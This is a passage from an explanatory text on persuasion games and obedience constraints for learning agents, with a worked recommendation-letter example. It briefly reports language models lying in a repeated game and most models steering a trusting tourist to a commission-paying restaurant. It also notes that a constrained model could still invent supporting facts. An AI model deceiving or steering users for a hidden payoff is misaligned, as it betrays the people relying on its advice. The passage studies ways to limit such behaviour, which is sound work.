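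Neither condition makes the sender's messages informative. A penalty for lies may make messages more truthful but less informative, because a car seller can avoid the penalty by replacing facts with praise such as "a pleasure to own", which no one could prove false.

*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* offers some evidence that reputation can make messages more truthful. In its repeated game, the receiver's distrust eventually brought the sender's lying down to a fairly low rate, but information was lost whenever the receiver stopped listening. In Pham's restaurant experiment, however, a record of past dealings did not stop most models from steering a trusting tourist to the restaurant that paid commission.

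### Advice worth following

A designer can also limit the sender's strategy directly, so that the receiver never does worse by following the advice than by choosing another action. In the theory of persuasion with commitment, such limits are called obedience constraints. Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapt them to senders and receivers that learn. If $\sigma(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the sender recommends action $a$ in state $s$, the basic constraint is

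$$\sum_sP(s)\,\sigma(a\mid s)\,[u_R(s,a)-u_R(s,a')]\ge0\quad\text{for all }a,a'.$$

In the professor's letter-writing game described earlier, a third of the students are strong, and the recruiter gains 1 from a strong hire and loses 1 from a weak one. If the professor recommends every strong student and a fraction $x$ of the weak ones, the constraint on "hire" is

$$\tfrac13-\tfrac23x\ge0,$$

so $x$ can be at most 1/2, the fraction that the professor would choose anyway under commitment. The constraint limits false recommendations without ruling them out, and at this limit the recruiter still gains nothing. A designer who wanted the recruiter to benefit could require the left-hand side to be at least 0.2, which would lower the maximum $x$ to 0.2.

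Even the basic constraint is difficult to satisfy when the agents have to learn. Early in training, the sender's messages are nearly random, so the receiver learns to ignore them and the sender loses any reason to improve. Lin and colleagues point out that messages that only name an action make this worse, because the receiver can only obey or ignore them, and a few bad recommendations teach it to ignore them all. They therefore allow more messages than actions and let the receiver respond to each message with varying probabilities. They also adjust the sender's training to account for how changing its messages would change the receiver's actions.

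Lin and colleagues report that the method works in a recommendation-letter game and in a game about reaching goals. Their agents are reinforcement learners that exchange abstract signals, and the work predates the language-model persuasion experiments described earlier. A trainer could apply the same constraint to a language model by lowering its reward whenever its recommendations would leave the receiver worse off on average. The trainer would need to know the receiver's payoffs and the true states during training, but not once the model is in use. The constraint would limit how often the advice is bad, but the model could still support good advice with invented facts.
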